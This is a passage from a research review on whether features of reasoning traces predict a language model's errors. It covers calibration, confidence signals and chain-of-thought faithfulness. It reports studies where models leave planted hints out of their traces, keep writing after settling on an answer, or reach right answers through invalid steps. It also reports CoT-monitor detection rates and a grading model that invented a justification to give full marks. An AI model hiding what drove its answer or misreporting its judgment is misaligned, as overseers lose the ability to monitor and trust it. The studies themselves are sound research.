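*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (2025) finds that both too much and too little branching are associated with errors. *AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some evidence. Traces with wrong answers had more backtracking, branching and uncertainty around the middle. The earliest sign of a wrong answer was an unresolved contradiction, which was more common in these traces from the first steps.

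Banfi and colleagues went furthest in separating structure from words. They trained a neural network on the graph alone to predict whether three models had answered graduate-level science questions correctly. It was right 65% to 71% of the time, between 3 and 8 percentage points better than a prediction based on length. Its predictions of correct answers relied most on the first fifth or quarter of the steps, which were mainly planning, while its predictions of wrong answers relied more on later steps that combined many earlier ones.

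A similar network identified 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of the steps that GPT-5 Mini had labelled as hallucinated. We would expect this if a false step can have the same links as a true one, as in the Quito and Nairobi example.

None of this shows that structure predicts errors better than words do. The neural network that used 25 words was right 61% to 68% of the time, but it was tested on different models and questions. A fair comparison would test both kinds of scorer on the same traces and compare attempts at the same question.

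### Changing the structure

To find out whether abandoned branches cause errors, Feng and colleagues edited traces that had ended in a wrong answer. They cut off each trace at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then deleted the branch, or replaced it with a short summary, and repeated the test. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

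| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch helped in every case, by 8 to 14 points. It seems that an idea can still influence a model after the model drops it. For GPT-oss-120B, even a summary of the first failed branch did nearly as much harm as the branch itself.

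The experiment doesn't show that abandoning a branch is harmful in general, because the researchers edited only traces that had gone wrong. The more of such a trace the model continues from, the more likely it is to repeat whatever made the attempt fail. Deleting a different stretch of the same length might also have helped. Testing this would show how much of the gain comes from removing a failed branch specifically.

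Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the effect of each part of a trace without deleting anything. They stopped it at many points and had the model finish it 128 times from each. The share of correct endings estimates what they call the potential of the partial trace $c_{<t}$ for question $x$, where $y$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the right one:

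$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};x)=P(y=y^*\mid c_{<t},x)$$

Even in traces that ended correctly, the potential often fell sharply. In one trace, the model tried a well-known inequality. The step was valid but gave too loose a bound, and the chance of success dropped. It rose again when the model noticed that two of the unknowns had to be equal. An episode scheme could easily give both steps the same label, because they differ in whether the idea suits this problem.

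Li, Kargupta and colleagues tried to change the structure of models' reasoning by prompting them to follow the order of elements most associated with success on each type of problem. For example, successful traces tended to pick out the relevant features of a problem first, whereas models usually began by reasoning forward from the facts. The instructions raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.3% for the five strongest models, barely changed it for the middle five, and lowered it by 3.6 points for the weakest five.

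The strongest models gained the most on dilemmas, 18.8 points. But dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 graded the answers against a reference written by another model. The instructions for dilemmas were also 1,215 words long and may have led to fuller answers rather than better judgment. Comparing them with equally long instructions that put the same elements in a different order would test whether the order matters.

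### Two methods are not two perspectives

Some of these features resemble the two parts of integrative complexity. Branching looks like differentiation, the recognition of several perspectives, and a step that combines several earlier ones looks like integration. This invented trace, with its probable episode labels, shows why the resemblance is misleading:

| Sentence | Episode |
|---|---|
| We need to count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. | Read |
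| Maybe I could list them all. | Explore |
| Hmm. | Monitor |
| Adding the multiples of 3 to the multiples of 5 counts the multiples of 15 twice, so I have to subtract them once. | Analyze |
| 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | Implement |
| Let me check by counting the numbers divisible by neither. | Verify |
| There are 53 of those, and 100 − 53 = 47. | Implement |
| The answer is 47. | Answer |

The trace drops one method, uses a second and checks the result with a third. It contains two of the transitions associated with correct answers, Explore to Monitor and Monitor to Analyze. But all three methods address the same question by the same standard. If two of them disagreed, at least one would contain a mistake, so there is nothing to weigh. A trained coder would probably call the passage unscorable because it is almost all calculation, or give it a 1.

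Step labels can miss a difference that the wording shows. The metro forecast that scored 5 stated a trade-off between safety testing and the opening date. The episode scheme would probably label that sentence as another Analyze step, just as it would if the sentence had only added another reason to expect a delay.

Backtracking is also a poor proxy for differentiation. A model that writes "that doesn't work" and moves on has rejected the alternative, and rejecting an alternative doesn't count as differentiation under the coding rules.

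Whether integration looks like a good sign depends on which proxy a researcher chooses. "Decomposition and integration" was associated with correct answers, but it means assembling the parts of a solution, as when the trace above adds 33 and 20. Network organization is closer to what psychologists mean by integration, and it was associated with wrong answers in both people and models. So were the steps that combined many earlier ones in the graphs of Banfi and colleagues.

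None of these schemes assigns an integrative complexity score, so testing the idea on models would require applying the scale itself, with some adaptation. Many paragraphs drawn at random from a long trace would contain only calculation. A model may also dismiss a consideration and return to it fifty paragraphs later, which a coder reading one paragraph would miss. It might work better to score the passage where the model settles on its answer, with the earlier text as context.

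Forecasts would be a better test than mathematics because they often involve conflicting considerations. Coders who don't know the outcome could score dialectical and elaborative complexity separately in several forecasts by the same model on the same question. If the more dialectical forecasts had better Brier scores, differences between questions or models couldn't explain that result.

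## Can trace features tell how confident to be in a model's answer?

Someone deciding whether to act on a model's answer needs to know how likely it is to be right. A count of hedges or abandoned steps doesn't give that probability directly, but researchers can estimate it from these counts using past traces whose answers they have checked. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how well simpler methods work, such as asking the model how sure it is.

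### From features to probabilities

Suppose a team has many checked traces from one model. The team splits the traces into three groups by question, so that all attempts at the same question stay together. Otherwise a feature could seem to predict errors just because it identifies a question the model always gets wrong.

On the first group, the team fits a logistic regression, which converts the number of hedges $h$ into a probability $p$ that the answer is right. In this invented example the result is

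$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=2.2-0.44h$$

This gives 90% for a trace with no hedges, 50% for one with five and 10% for one with ten. A real system would use more features. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) uses the same kind of regression to combine several, including how much a trace meanders and how often repeated attempts reach the same answer.

The team uses the second group to recalibrate the probabilities, because a regression fitted to limited data often makes them too extreme. Here, unhedged answers are right 80% of the time, not the predicted 90%, and answers with ten hedges are right 20% of the time, not the predicted 10%. Multiplying the predicted log-odds by 0.63 corrects both.

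The third group provides a test on 200 new answers:

| Hedges | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 of 80 right | 8 of 20 right | 80% right |
| 5 | 21 of 30 right | 9 of 30 right | 50% right |
| 10 | 5 of 10 right | 3 of 30 right | 20% right |

The model itself stated 90% confidence in every answer, although only 59% were right.

| Probabilities | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
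|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model (always 90%) | 0.338 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Stated by the model, recalibrated (always 59%) | 0.242 | 0 | 0.50 |
| From hedges | 0.194 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| From hedges, recalibrated | 0.187 | 0 | 0.75 |

The calibration errors of zero are idealised, because real groups of questions never match this exactly.

The hedge count has a Brier score of 0.187, compared with 0.338 for the model's stated confidence. Nearly two thirds of that improvement comes from lowering the stated confidence from 90% to 59%, which requires no information from the trace, so a fair comparison recalibrates both signals. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) applies a similar check to model forecasters by comparing them with a base rate that ignores the content of the questions.

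### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose the team applies its recalibrated probabilities to a batch of only hard questions like those in the table. Unhedged answers still get a probability of 80%, but only 40% of them are right. The calibration error rises from 0 to 0.21, and the Brier score rises to 0.231. Giving every answer a probability of 25%, the accuracy on hard questions, would result in a Brier score of 0.188.

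AUROC falls much less, from 0.75 to 0.68. The hedge count still helps decide which answers to check first, even though the probabilities based on it are now worse than giving every answer the same probability. The team could recalibrate by checking some answers from the new batch, but only if someone notices the change.

Recalibration can't help if the feature stops separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested trace length in eight models. Length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 on a standard set of mathematics problems, but this fell by 0.079 to 0.220 on questions from outside that set. Of the signals compared, length transferred least well.

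A length threshold is also hard to transfer from one benchmark to another. According to *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.33 times as long as the median right one on one benchmark and 4.79 times as long on another. The lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped a lot on all four benchmarks.

*CoRA* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from surface linguistic features alone. The features worked best on mathematics, while on medical and elementary science questions many AUROC values were between 0.50 and 0.60. A medical answer may depend on whether the model knows one fact, and its writing may not change when it has that fact wrong.

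### What the other signals require

Text features compete with four other sources of information about an answer:

| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | The full trace | Almost none for word counts, or another model call for a judge |
| Stated confidence | Ability to prompt the model | A few words of output, or a second pass over the trace |
| Agreement between attempts | Ability to run the model repeatedly | Another full or partial attempt each time |
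| Token probabilities | The probabilities of the words or word pieces the model could write next | Almost none |
| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it runs, which usually requires its weights | Checked answers to train a classifier, then almost none |

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three ways of estimating a model's internal confidence and gives examples where they assign different values to the same reasoning. There is no single "true" confidence to check a text score against, so the best test is to compare the score with whether the answers are right.

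### Asking the model

Stated confidence is the easiest alternative to obtain, but it depends on when the user asks for it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a probability stated before the model starts reasoning from one stated after it has answered. The earlier probability estimates the model's chance of solving the question, so it can't be used to choose between attempts, whereas the later one can reflect what happened in a particular attempt.

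Calibration also depends on the questions. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were overconfident by about 80 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, but *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models' stated confidence is well calibrated. Both can be true because the same high confidence may be justified on easy questions but excessive on hard ones.

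In a second pass, a model acting as a judge can read the finished trace and rate the answer. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), judges given different instructions differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, even though they read the same traces. A poor result from one judge therefore doesn't show that the trace lacks useful information.

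*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tests whether stated confidence contains information that token probabilities don't. It removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict and examines the remainder. In models that didn't write reasoning traces, the remainder predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or withhold it, but was generally no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right.

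Stated confidence did better in reasoning models, where it separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons. But even in those models, it was more closely related to how readily the model committed to an answer than to whether the answer was correct.

### Running it again

The usual way to measure agreement is to run the model many times and count how often each answer appears. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) found a version that takes less compute. They cut each trace three-quarters of the way through, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether it reached the same answer. On science olympiad problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66% of its right answers but only 22% of its wrong ones.

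They compared this "prefix consistency" with other signals for five models on four sets of mathematics and science problems. Averaging their published results over the twenty combinations gives:

| Signal | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.80 |
| Token confidence near the end of the trace | 0.57 | 0.35 to 0.76 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
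| Stated confidence from 0 to 100 | 0.53 | 0.44 to 0.61 |
| Token confidence over the whole trace | 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Token confidence in the least confident stretches | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.64 |

These figures compare attempts at the same question, which is a much harder test than the one on which trace length reached 0.9.

For one model, Ministral 3 14B, all three measures of token confidence scored below 0.5 on every set of problems. Its wrong attempts tended to have higher token confidence than its right ones, so trusting the confident attempts would have been worse than guessing. The only way to find this out was to check some of the model's answers first.

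Weighting votes by prefix consistency also typically matched the best accuracy of an ordinary majority vote with less than a quarter of the generated text. But the method requires restarting the model from the middle of its trace, which an outside user can't do if the developer hides the trace.

### Predicting correctness without reading the text

In May 2026, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested how much token probabilities reveal on their own. At each position $i$ in a trace, they took the 20 likeliest next tokens and calculated

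$$c_i=-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20}\log P_i(j)$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th likeliest token. If the model is almost certain what comes next, the other 19 candidates have tiny probabilities and $c_i$ is high. The sequence of these values is the trace's confidence trajectory.

NeuralConf is a small neural network trained on the last 2,048 values from each trace. It never received the question, the reasoning or the answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output produced the traces, attempting each question 128 times. NeuralConf separated right traces from wrong ones better than a simple average of token confidence did, and the most informative values were near the end of the trace.

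They then used NeuralConf to weight the votes of the 128 attempts, which improved accuracy only slightly:

| Test set | Majority vote | Weighted by NeuralConf |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (science and mathematics subjects) | 81.7% | 82.4% |

With 300 test questions in each set, these are gains of about two, one and two questions. A majority vote is hard to improve when most attempts already agree. Some of NeuralConf's success may also come from recognising easy questions, which doesn't help in a vote.

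On ReClor, a multiple-choice test of logical reading, NeuralConf was only modestly better than chance with the same model but did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) also finds that how uncertainty changes over a trace strongly predicts whether the answer is correct in mathematics and logic. The evidence for this kind of signal therefore comes mostly from problems with definite solutions.

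### Looking inside the model

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used Qwen3-8B's internal activations after four tokens of reasoning to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem. A linear classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84. Next-token uncertainty and length combined reached only 0.59 after eight tokens.

Four tokens are too few to contain much reasoning, so the classifier was probably detecting how hard the problem was for the model. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones. Predicting correctness from the easy/hard label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. The classifier reached 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones, so it detected something beyond that label.

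The experiment also capped solutions at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. Many of these probably counted as wrong because they were unfinished. If so, the classifier may partly have learned to predict which solutions would be long.

Activations later in the trace may reveal more about the particular attempt. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) tracked two activation patterns associated with uncertainty as Qwen3-8B worked on mathematics and science questions. The patterns started at similar levels in right and wrong traces. Near the end, they shifted sharply towards confidence in right traces but still indicated uncertainty in wrong ones. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that token probabilities are most informative near the end.

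### Does the text add anything?

A text feature can predict errors on its own but add little to an existing signal. In the example of 200 invented answers, repeated attempts might agree on all the easy questions and disagree on all the hard ones. Probabilities based on agreement alone, 82% when attempts agree and 25% when they disagree, would then have a Brier score of 0.165. Adding the hedge count would improve the score by 0.016, to 0.149. Without agreement, the hedge count improved the score by 0.055, from 0.242 to 0.187, so more than two thirds of that improvement came from information that agreement also provides.

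A proper test would fit one regression to the four other signals and another to the same signals plus text features, then compare their Brier scores on new questions. No published study seems to have done this with all four.

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) describes one of the closest designs. Its classifier predicts correctness from 19 features of the question and 21 surface features of the reasoning that a model writes before judging, yes or no, whether it can answer. Comparing this classifier with a version that uses only the question features shows how much the reasoning text improves the prediction. Comparing it with the model's own yes-or-no judgment is less informative about the text, because that judgment omits degrees of confidence. The classifier could predict correctness better than the judgment does even if a stated percentage would have contained all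 the information in the text.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a trace's text may add information to the model's stated confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds no consistent relation between changes in a trace's length and changes in the model's confidence. Since longer traces often have higher error rates, length may contain information about correctness that the model's confidence leaves out.

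Text features probably add less to token probabilities, because the two overlap. A model is likely to be uncertain about its next word where it writes "wait" or "maybe". For now, the best argument for text features is that they are useful when someone has a trace but can't run the model again or see inside it.

### Agreement fails for forecasts

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* found a correlation of 0.19 between EQM scores and the accuracy of people's single forecasts. Forecasting by models is the closest match to this evidence. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) introduced Prophet Arena in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which has models forecast live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news reports and market prices, then gives probabilities and a short rationale.

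By October 2025, 1,367 events had resolved, 76% of them about sport. The best model, GPT-5 at high effort, had a Brier score of 0.184. The market's prices scored 0.187, so the two were about equally accurate.

On a sample of 100 events, Yang and colleagues compared the probability a model stated with the share of "yes" answers it gave when it answered the question ten times. The share of "yes" answers was a far worse forecast. For GPT-5, it had a Brier score of 0.239, compared with 0.165 for the stated probability (lower is better). That is close to the 0.25 a model would get by always saying 50%. The other four models showed the same pattern.

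In mathematics, disagreement between a model's attempts is a sign that it can't reliably solve the problem, but in forecasting, attempts can agree even when the outcome is uncertain. A forecaster asked ten times about an event it considers 70% likely may answer "yes" every time, even though the chance of the event is still 70%.

Training also affects the probabilities that models state. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained forecasters with five scoring rules that all reward honest probabilities, but the resulting models differed in calibration.

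### Five ratings of a forecast's reasoning

Prophet Arena also rates the reasoning behind forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4 scores each rationale from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. These are the averages for three of the models:

| Dimension | What the judge rates | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Use of reliable, relevant sources | 3.69 | 3.57 | 2.97 |
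| Evidence extraction | Finding and interpreting the relevant facts | 3.66 | 3.66 | 2.88 |
| Reasoning synthesis | Weighing and combining the evidence | 4.14 | 3.19 | 2.29 |
| Reasoning-to-prediction | Turning the argument into a fitting probability | 3.97 | 3.67 | 2.37 |
| Uncertainty | Recognising unknowns and counterarguments | 3.94 | 3.74 | 2.87 |

Reasoning synthesis is the closest of these to integration, and it varies the most between models.

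To check the judge, people rated 170 of the predictions without knowing which model had written them or what score the judge had given. Their ratings differed from the judge's by 0.37 to 0.44 points on average, depending on the dimension, and more than 94% were within one point.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neither figure accounts for agreement by chance. Most of the models' average scores were between 3 and 4, and two raters who each tossed a coin to choose between 3 and 4 would differ by only 0.5 on average and would always be within one point. A statistic that corrects for chance, such as Cohen's kappa, would be more convincing.

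Models with better ratings made better forecasts. Across the eleven models with published ratings, the average rating correlates at −0.87 with the Brier score. Without the three lowest-rated models, the correlation is −0.61, and three of the remaining eight are versions of GPT-5. Yang and colleagues conclude that synthesis and turning arguments into probabilities mainly cause the differences in accuracy. But stronger models may simply be better at both writing rationales and forecasting.

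The paper's own experiment gives some reason for doubt. It compared forecasts made with the default prompt to forecasts made with a prompt that asked for more explicit reasoning. The Brier score didn't change significantly for any of the twelve models.

The published ratings are averages for each model, so they don't show whether a model's better-argued forecasts are more accurate than its worse-argued ones. No published study seems to have related the features of each model rationale to the Brier score of its forecast, as the EQM study did for people.

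### Right and wrong forecasts compared

The nearest substitute comes from *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark that reports measures of reasoning separately for correct and incorrect forecasts. It uses questions whose outcomes are known, but gives the model a simulated date and only articles published before that date. In some conditions, the model also draws a graph of the events it expects to matter and how they affect one another.

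Another AI system with access to the outcome builds a reference graph of what happened. Key-event recall is the share of the five most important reference events that appear in the forecaster's graph. Source precision is the share of the forecaster's sources that were also used for the reference graph.

Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 questions. They excluded questions that had opened before a model's training data ended, which left 525 forecasts in each condition. Excluding them lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy without sources from 69.2% to 52.7%.

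| Condition | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph, no search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, no graph | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and graph | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and graph | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Search and graph, one day before the outcome | Key-event recall | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| Search and graph, one day before the outcome | Source precision | 70.1% | 64.8% |

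Correct forecasts scored higher throughout, but most of the gaps were small. With search and a graph, correct forecasts included an average of 0.54 of the five key events, and incorrect ones included 0.40. The only large gap was 14.6 points in source precision, and it ranged from −3.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 29.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

Differences between questions could explain part of these gaps, since a well-covered event may be easier both to research and to predict. The scores are also affected by hindsight, because the reference contains events that led to the actual outcome, and a model that expects that outcome is more likely to look for them. A model that expected the opposite would score lower even if it had reasoned just as well. The references were also imperfect, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked.

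Drawing the graph didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Models that could search were right 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one. Chi and colleagues suggest that models struggle to convert evidence into a probability. The EQM results for people also suggest that this step matters, since the fit between argument and probability had the largest positive weight.

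## Does a trace show the reasoning that produced the answer?

A model working out the perimeter of a right triangle may write that the longest side is 16 and then add 13, the correct length, to the other two sides. Its answer is right but doesn't follow from the written steps. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites cases like this as evidence that models correct mistakes without writing the correction down.

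If this is common, a structural score may describe text that had little to do with the answer. Researchers have studied this by altering traces, planting hints in the prompt, and using problems whose steps a program can check.

### Changing or cutting the trace

In the simplest test, researchers replace the whole trace with "..." and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer didn't depend on the text, but the trace may still describe how the model reasoned. Even when the answer does depend on the text, the model may use it in a way no reader could follow.

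Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested individual steps with the kind of resampling that Bachmann and colleagues used. They had a model continue its trace 50 times from each point, but counted how often it reached its original answer, right or wrong. They defined a step's importance as the change in this rate after the model wrote the step. In one trace, a remark that the setup might contain an error left the rate unchanged, while a similar remark about the coordinates of one point uncovered a wrong sign and raised the rate from 52% to 94%.

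Steps that changed the chance by more than 10 points were rare, making up about 2% of steps in the smallest model. Du and colleagues trained other models to find them from the text alone. In traces with wrong answers, 55% to 60% of the steps these models ranked in the top 0.5% were important, compared with only 8% to 16% in traces with right answers. Because the measurements were noisy, even a perfect ranking would have reached only roughly 60% to 70%. So the text of a successful trace contains little information about which step mattered.

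Du and colleagues point out that this measure can miss a calculation the answer depends on. If the model is almost certain to do that calculation next, writing it down doesn't change the chance of success.

### Writing on after the answer is settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to an answer with when the answer appears in its trace. They split the traces of nine open models on seven benchmarks into steps. At the end of each step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into word probabilities. They counted the model as committed if this probability was above 30%.

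Suppose a trace has ten steps, the probability passes 30% at step 3 and stays above it, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The two measures disagree on steps 3 to 7, so agreement is 50%. Actual agreement averaged 61.9% and ranged from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers' detectors flagged 168,302 mismatches. In 58.0% of them, the probability barely moved while the model went on writing what looked like reasoning. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace off at one of them gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step.

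A 30% probability is a low threshold for commitment, although the results were similar at values from 10% to 50%. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it counts a trace as perfect agreement if neither the activations nor the text ever reaches that answer.

Steps written after the answer is settled may not affect it, but they still add to the trace's length and hedge count. Readers can't easily tell which steps these are. Three language models that saw only the text categorized 82% of the cases they inspected differently from the detectors, though the categories overlap, which exaggerates the disagreement.

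### Planting a hint

Researchers can also add a hint to a question, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they check whether its trace mentions the hint. When Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was only 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the suggested answer before.

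These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, while the judge gave 53.9%. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas the judge assessed whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account leaves things out. They sampled many traces per question and found that one small model, given the professor hint, had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts. But if attempts are independent, a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would reach 89% ($1-0.87^{16}\approx0.89$),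 and a user who reads one trace would usually not see the hint mentioned.

Their stronger evidence is that replacing a trace's text with "..." often changed the answer, even when the trace didn't mention the hint. This happened in up to 60% of such cases for one model and hint. So the model was using the text even though the text left out an important influence.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, a 2025 paper, finds unfaithful traces on ordinary prompts too, but at fairly low rates.

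### Right answers with invalid steps

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities each calculation needs, so a program can check every step of a trace. The program checks that the model has defined each quantity before using it, that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the trace ends with the quantity the question asks for.

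In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the gut). To count a manatee's organs, the model must add glands to ilea. If it adds manatees to ilea, it gets the same number, but the step is invalid.

The researchers trained a small model only on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty.

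| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

At the hardest level, 51% of these invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic. The program found the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem, so anyone scoring only the structure of the text would miss it. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, because answers range only from 0 to 22 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

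In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. The model learned to write scrambled openings, so none of its traces was valid. It still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without a trace. A trace can evidently help a model calculate even when part of it makes no sense to a reader.

Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace doesn't rule out sound reasoning inside the model, and that the models they tested are far smaller than leading ones. A simple error count understates how well leading models did in Yeadon and colleagues' physics tests. Of the models' 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, only two lacked a valid argument for the answer. In the other 22, the false steps were in side remarks or abandoned attempts, were corrected by the model, or didn't affect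 the conclusion.

### What the text leaves out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, a paper from 2026, defines a complete trace as one that contains all the information in the prompt that is relevant to the answer. With $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer, this means that

$$I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$$

In words, once someone knows the trace, the prompt tells them almost nothing more about the answer.

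A score based only on $C$ can't test this. Suppose a model writes the same six sentences in support of answer B twice, once after working it out and once because the prompt included a professor's hint. The texts are identical, so their scores must be too. Giving the scorer the prompt would reveal the hint, but not an influence from training, such as a habit of choosing the first option.

Human readers can sometimes spot a gap because they know what a good argument should include. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people a picture of a social situation with a model's moral verdict on it and an explanation. Some explanations were sound, but in others the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

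| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Since 15.5% of readers reported errors in sound explanations, the share who really noticed an omission may be closer to a quarter. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Readers reported errors more often in hedged explanations (50.4%) than in those with confident wording, such as "definitely" (40.5%), but tone had no significant effect on trust.

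Six models given the same task also caught omissions least often, at 30% to 68%, compared with 70% to 94% for contradictions. A prompt specifically about omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also caused false alarms on half of the sound explanations.

Omissions were also the most common error in explanations the six models wrote themselves, at 56% to 68%. Park and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all the explanations, but they also give GPT-5.2 an overall error rate of 23%, so the figures are more likely shares of the errors. Either way, readers are least likely to notice the most common error. The study covered only moral judgments about pictures, so the proportions could be different in mathematics or forecasting.

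### Can a score be useful if the trace is unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues argue that traces aren't enough to explain a model's decisions without further checks, but still value them for communication. They don't conclude that text scores are worthless, though one could, since a trace can leave out what decided the answer and continue long after the model has settled on it.

A score can predict errors without measuring their cause. If hard questions make a model both hedge more and fail more, hedges will predict errors even when the words it writes don't affect its answer.

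METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports evidence for the reply in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Another model read each trace, without seeing the prompt, and judged whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3% of the traces that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those written without one. It still detected about 99% when the clues were so easy that the solver could use them without writing anything down, the kind that traces often fail to mention.

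The test was easier than real monitoring because the traces with clues came from problems the solver couldn't do, while those without came from problems it could sometimes do. The detector may have partly been recognising failed attempts. False alarms would also matter if clue use were rare. If 100 of 10,000 traces used a clue, the detector would flag 99 of them, along with about 376 traces that didn't use one.

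The reply does justify using text scores to flag doubtful answers. Someone who sends the lowest-scoring tenth of answers to a reviewer only needs to know that the score separates right answers from wrong ones on similar questions, which they can measure. The reply also justifies using the score to choose between attempts at one question, if the score separates right attempts from wrong ones at the same question.

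A high score on a trace doesn't justify calling the reasoning sound, even if it predicts that the answer is right. Suppose a model advises against a drug and its trace cites the patient's poor kidney function. The trace scores high, and 90% of answers with scores that high are right, so the doctor can reasonably give the advice a 90% chance of being right. But if a new test shows that the kidneys are healthy, the doctor can't tell from the score whether the advice still holds, because the model may not have based it on kidney function.

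A reviewer cannot use the score to find the step that needs fixing. The score may also stop predicting errors once training changes what models include in their traces.

A judge that reads for soundness can become lenient when the answer is correct. In an example from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), a model grading a solution detected that the steps were in reverse order, made up a justification and gave the solution full marks.

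### People also give reasons afterwards

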